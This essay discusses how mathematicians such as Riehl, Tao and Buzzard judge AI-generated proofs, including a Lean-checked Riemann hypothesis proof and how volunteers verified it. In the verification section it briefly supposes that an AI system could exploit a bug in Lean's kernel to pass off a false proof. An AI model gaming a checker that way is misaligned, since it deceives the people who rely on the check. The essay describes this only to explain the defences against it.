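Kevin Carlson, who took part in the category theorists' discussion that Blanchard began, liked Riehl's proposal but feared that formalization would soon be "the easy part". He argued that importance is much harder to verify than correctness and that language models tend to overstate it wildly. Readers of most papers want to know why the result matters before they wonder whether it is true. Carlson thought a machine could not supply that reason on its own. He wanted a human author to take responsibility for it and to write that part of the paper without AI.

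John Baez predicted many rigorous but boring proofs. He had in mind Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. He also expected results that nobody understands, which a program can find by searching. He wasn't much interested in the certainty that formalization offers. He wrote that important mistakes tend to get caught eventually, and that he was more likely to die falling down the stairs than to cause serious harm with a faulty proof.

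Blanchard pointed out that Riehl's norm includes human referees, who can judge whether a result is relevant. But a correct proof of a boring theorem is still a proof. Journals already reject boring papers without denying that their theorems are proved, and it seems sensible to keep that decision separate from a rule about what counts as a proof.

Carlson had made an exception for theorems that people already want proved, which he thought were the subject of a very small share of papers. OpenAI's October release consists of work on such problems. By the count of Leech and colleagues, it includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had argued for the importance of these results for years, so nobody has to do so now. The objection applies more strongly to theorems that an AI system chooses for itself.

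When Riehl asked in May 2026 whether AI-generated formal proofs sometimes do "more harm than good", she gave no examples on her slides. Myers's thousand proofs built on a bad definition would be an example. Henry Wilton described a different kind of harm in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He considers open problems a resource, built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. An unreadable proof uses up the problem before anyone has learned much from it. That harm would be smaller if Riehl is right that people keep looking for better proofs, though a young researcher may find it harder to build a career on the second proof of a theorem than on the first.

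### Solving problems and posing them

Riehl thinks mathematicians do much besides prove theorems. In her slides, she borrows Timothy Gowers's distinction between mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and those who mainly want to build and understand theories. She cites Maryna Viazovska's 2016 result on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions as an example of problem solving, and condensed mathematics as an example of theory building. Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze developed condensed mathematics, a framework for objects that are both algebraic and topological, over several hundred pages of lecture notes. On Science Friday, Riehl said that deciding which theorems are worth trying to prove is as important as proving them and "really what drives the field forward".

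At 41, Riehl was too old for a Fields Medal, but she said she was a much better mathematician than she had been 20 years earlier, partly because failing at many problems had given her better intuition for similar ones. She also said that new directions often arise when people talk at a chalkboard.

Her judgments about AI have aged unevenly. In August 2025, after AI models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, she wrote in Scientific American that she was "still not worried". One reason was that research problems can take "nine years, rather than nine hours". The next fourteen months went badly for that comparison:

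- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture on a question that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, namely how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI (2026) announced.
- At the start of August OpenAI published results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 each, though Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how often the same money had bought nothing.
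- In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The company announced this one week after starting work on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), amid questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.
- The results in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use each, on average.

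OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and released work on 372. OpenAI counts 63 percent of those as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. 42 percent come with complete Lean certificates. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width one, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing region along each edge. The model proved that there are none in the outermost eighth on either side. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)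 quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The AI proof of the full hypothesis that Cutts reported followed in November.

Riehl's second judgment has held up better. In March 2026 she said that nobody had seen AI systems "coming up with problem statements or new mathematical universes to explore". This was a little too strong even then, since Quanta Magazine had reported in 2025 that mathematicians were using machine learning to invent new conjectures. But the mathematicians were directing that work. The October release doesn't test her claim about posing problems, because people had already posed all 4,000 of its problems.

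Theory building is harder to separate from problem solving. Moshkovitz reports that the Unique Games proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", and mathematicians have often built theories around objects first devised for a single proof. If others find the code useful elsewhere, an AI will have contributed to a theory just by solving the problem it was given. Riehl's emphasis on conversation also looks less secure as a claim about where ideas come from. Almost all the October results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

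Mathematicians who responded in the days after the release disagreed about whether to fall back on the tasks Riehl names. In the collection by Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams wrote that the goal must always be human understanding and that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Roman Sauer, who had just found one of his favorite techniques in the AI solutions to two very different problems, warned that narrowing the field to whatever currently looks human would force mathematicians into "a diminishing role". Riehl is open to this criticism. She told Quanta that it was "hard for me to imagine" anyone but humans guiding mathematics. That describes her expectations, but she offered no reason why a machine could not do it.

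Henry Bradford feared that bright young people may no longer have the incentives to put in the years of effort it takes to become able to contribute to mathematics. This would be a problem even if posing questions stayed a human job, since by Riehl's account the judgment to choose a good problem comes partly from years of failing to solve others.

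## How Riehl compares with Terence Tao and Kevin Buzzard

Tao and Buzzard agree with Riehl more than most of her critics do. Buzzard brought her norm to the Lean forum, where Tao supported its purpose. Tao also thanks her for feedback on an early version of the lecture in which he sets out his own position. The three would still ask for different things before accepting an AI proof, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 made these differences concrete.

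### Tao on digesting proofs

Tao gave his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the published version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he assumes rather than argues that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians want from research.

Tao's example is problem solving. If the goal is to solve as many open problems as possible, people will announce many false solutions, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be impossible to follow, so someone has to write it up clearly. Even a clear write-up does little for the subject until other mathematicians absorb the ideas and use them. In the slowest stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, a result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the most valuable, and points out that AI models learned their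 mathematics from the results of this stage.

Mathematicians named only one of these stages, finding the proof, as a goal. This did little harm for a long time, because people who solved hard problems usually produced new techniques and trained students along the way. Tao expects AI to break this link, with proofs piling up faster than people can explain, referee or teach them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which covers exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization.

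Tao also thinks a proof can be too well written. When a human author struggles with a step, the paper usually shows signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help the reader see where to slow down. AI polishing may remove these signs and make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in the frustrated notes Tao wrote on it when he was young, and recalls that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. This is a problem for Riehl's norm, which requires a natural-language text but sets no standard for what a reader should be able to learn from it.

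Tao supports the Leiden Declaration, a set of 23 recommendations on AI and mathematics published in June 2026. It recommends that authors state which tools they used, and Tao thinks the profession must avoid "at all costs" a situation in which people use AI secretly for fear of criticism. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* calls this rule a sanction and notes that Tao published it three weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

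### Why Buzzard is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Since 2024 Buzzard has led a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he puts his confidence in the existing proof at 99.9 percent. The EPSRC, a British public research funder, gave him £1 million over five years. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and create a document in which people could explore the modern proof.

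In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had formalized the whole theorem in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which they used 29,500. Buzzard compiled the code on a 96-core machine, confirmed that it checked out, and wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". The agents had followed a 1995 account of the proof rather than the modern one, and added no ideas of their own. He guessed that Anthropic would not produce a document for human readers, so he still had to write one and make the additions to Mathlib.

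The prospect of machines checking the rest of the literature excited Buzzard. He says formalization has made him more "paranoid" about published mathematics than most of his colleagues. He is especially curious about the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. He expects machines to flag every incomplete argument there and to make refereeing far less painful.

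But Buzzard is wary of haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, written after OpenAI's October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed a large, coordinated formalization effort but warned that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard also thinks an AI system should deliver more than a certificate. *ai for mathematicians* (2025) quotes an older post in which he asks for systems that can "prove this theorem, correctly, and explain what makes the proof work".

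### Which AI proofs each would accept

Of the three, only Riehl requires formalization. Tao quotes the Leiden recommendation that authors provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". In his 2026 posts, Buzzard explains how to judge a formal proof but does not require one.

Suppose an AI system finds a proof in a field that cannot yet be formalized in Lean, and the author masters the argument and lectures on it well. Tao's rule would let the author publish, but under Riehl's norm the text would not count as a proof. In practice Tao and Riehl may be closer, since Riehl told the forum that formalizing only the delicate part often makes sense. Now suppose the author cannot follow the argument at all, but submits complete Lean code and an AI-written explanation, and expert referees approve both. That would satisfy Riehl's norm, but Tao would tell the author not to publish.

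Their reasons for wanting formal proofs overlap more than their rules do. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that experienced readers judge a proof by its "smell" before they check any steps. A clear strategy that builds on earlier successes is a good sign, partly because it makes a small mistake easier to repair. Smell is a poor guide to AI text, which can look flawless and still contain an absurd error. Riehl gives much the same account of why human proofs deserve more trust. Klowden and Tao see proof assistants as a possible remedy for papers too long for referees to check line by line, whoever wrote them.

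Buzzard trusts human authors less than Riehl does. She holds machines to a higher standard than she does mathematicians, while he wants machines to check mathematicians' papers too. They differ in emphasis, since Riehl also tells audiences about the mistakes Voevodsky found in his own work. None of the three thinks that a formal check explains why a theorem is true.

### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

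On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page paper describing the result. An AI-written draft of 250,000 pages also existed, but Cutts reports that Alpöge considered it "slop" and thought it would be inappropriate to dump it on mathematicians.

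Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had listed four questions that people should ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-written proof. He was thinking of OpenAI's October release, where nobody had yet run all the tests on many of the results. Volunteers answered all four questions about Alpöge's code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and explains what they checked.

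Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem. He gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. He says that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Definitions can also be hard to check. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check, because it was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions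 in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement.

Next, somebody has to compile the code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof. Alpöge's library has 175,187 modules, and dozens of people compiled it without errors.

A library can compile without proving the intended theorem, for instance if it changes a definition so that the final theorem keeps its name but becomes trivial. The volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, much as Kim Morrison had proposed in the forum thread a year earlier. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have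 assumed the conclusion.

That left the possibility of a bug in Lean's kernel, which had recently had one. An AI system could exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. The volunteers exported the proof to an inert file, where malicious code in the library couldn't affect it, and ran it through Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have also been mathematically proven, assuming set theory, to reject every false proof. These checks didn't require anyone to read the 17 million lines.

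### The norm applied to the Riemann proof

Buzzard noticed at once that an explanation was missing. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao responded on the day of the release by ranking three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he put a readable paper on the Euler equations of fluid flow at one end and the Riemann proof at the other.

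The Riemann proof came much sooner than Tao had expected. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that on a podcast five weeks earlier Tao had said that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem, and had guessed that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The bad forecast doesn't undermine his lecture, because he had asked his audience simply to assume that AI would become capable. The proof is still incomplete under the rule he gave in that lecture until somebody can explain it.

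Riehl's norm has more parts. The assessment below applies its wording to the proof as Alpöge released it and is not based on any comment by Riehl about the case.

- **Formalization of all definitions, theorems and proofs:** Alpöge supplied this. His library depends directly only on Mathlib.
- **Acceptance by the proof assistant:** Lean accepted the code, and so did several independent checkers.
- **A natural-language proof:** This is missing. The four-page paper is far too short to contain the argument, and Alpöge withheld the long draft.
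- **Expert vetting of the formalization:** Experts vetted the statement but nobody read the code. This may be enough, since Riehl has said that the reader of a formal proof only needs to understand the terms in the statement.
- **Expert vetting of the paired text:** Referees had no such text to vet.

Under the norm, mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis is true but have nothing they may call a proof. That is an awkward way to describe 17 million lines of code that establish a theorem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities call such code a proof without hesitation. Tao's "incomplete" fits the situation better. In practice, under either verdict, mathematicians still need an explanation that people can follow.

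McBurnett reports that by 30 November a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had directed AI models to write a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that lists the steps it still assumes without proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

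The proof's outline is already fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that, for any small ε, there are arbitrarily large Y such that certain sums over the primes up to *x* stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every *x* from Y to Y^(3/2). This bound rules out zeros to the right of the center line, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. All the difficulty is in the estimate, which uses Galois representations and other advanced tools from modern number theory. The atlas refers readers to the Lean code for that part, and its makers have checked only some of the pieces separately.

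A referee applying Riehl's norm to one of the new expositions would also have to confirm that it describes the proof Lean checked. Torres summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The code can be correct while the text beside it contains a different argument that nobody has verified. Riehl's demand that experts examine both versions is a sensible precaution against this.

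### Whether code that nobody understands is a proof

Riehl's norm is a policy about what mathematicians should accept. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make a stronger claim about what a proof is. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives you reasons to believe a theorem that you can, in principle, check yourself without relying on anyone's word. For most of history, proofs could do this because mathematicians could understand the ideas in them and pass those ideas on to others. The magazine's summary of their position adds that a proof must give people insight, and that the AI "proofs" have not done so. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because a program accepted Alpöge's code has learned that it is true but does not understand why.

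The best reply begins with David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which is about a century old. Nesterov (2026) restates it in *Can AI truly prove anything?* as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "A implies B". The definition does not mention a reader. Lean's rules differ in detail from Hilbert's, but Alpöge's code is a proof in the same sense.

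According to the standard explanation, which De Toffoli and Duede recount, ordinary proofs establish their conclusions despite gaps and small mistakes because someone could in principle turn them into formal proofs. If this is what makes an ordinary proof sound, it seems odd not to call the formal proof itself a proof. Readers of the code also have to trust other people less than one might expect. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and anyone who distrusts the existing checkers can write a new one. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that readers of an ordinary research paper usually take many earlier theorems on trust.

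Another proof that appeared the same day makes their position harder to defend. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and a colleague of Vakil's had already spent months on it. Within hours, people were writing to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. De Toffoli and Duede can consistently reject both documents, since they do not hold that being readable is enough. But it would be strange to consider Masullo's draft closer to a proof than Alpöge's code because people could read it.

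They are more convincing when they say that the ideas in a proof should sustain and extend mathematics, though the code has led to some further work. Within ten days, Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number fields, conditional on three published theorems.
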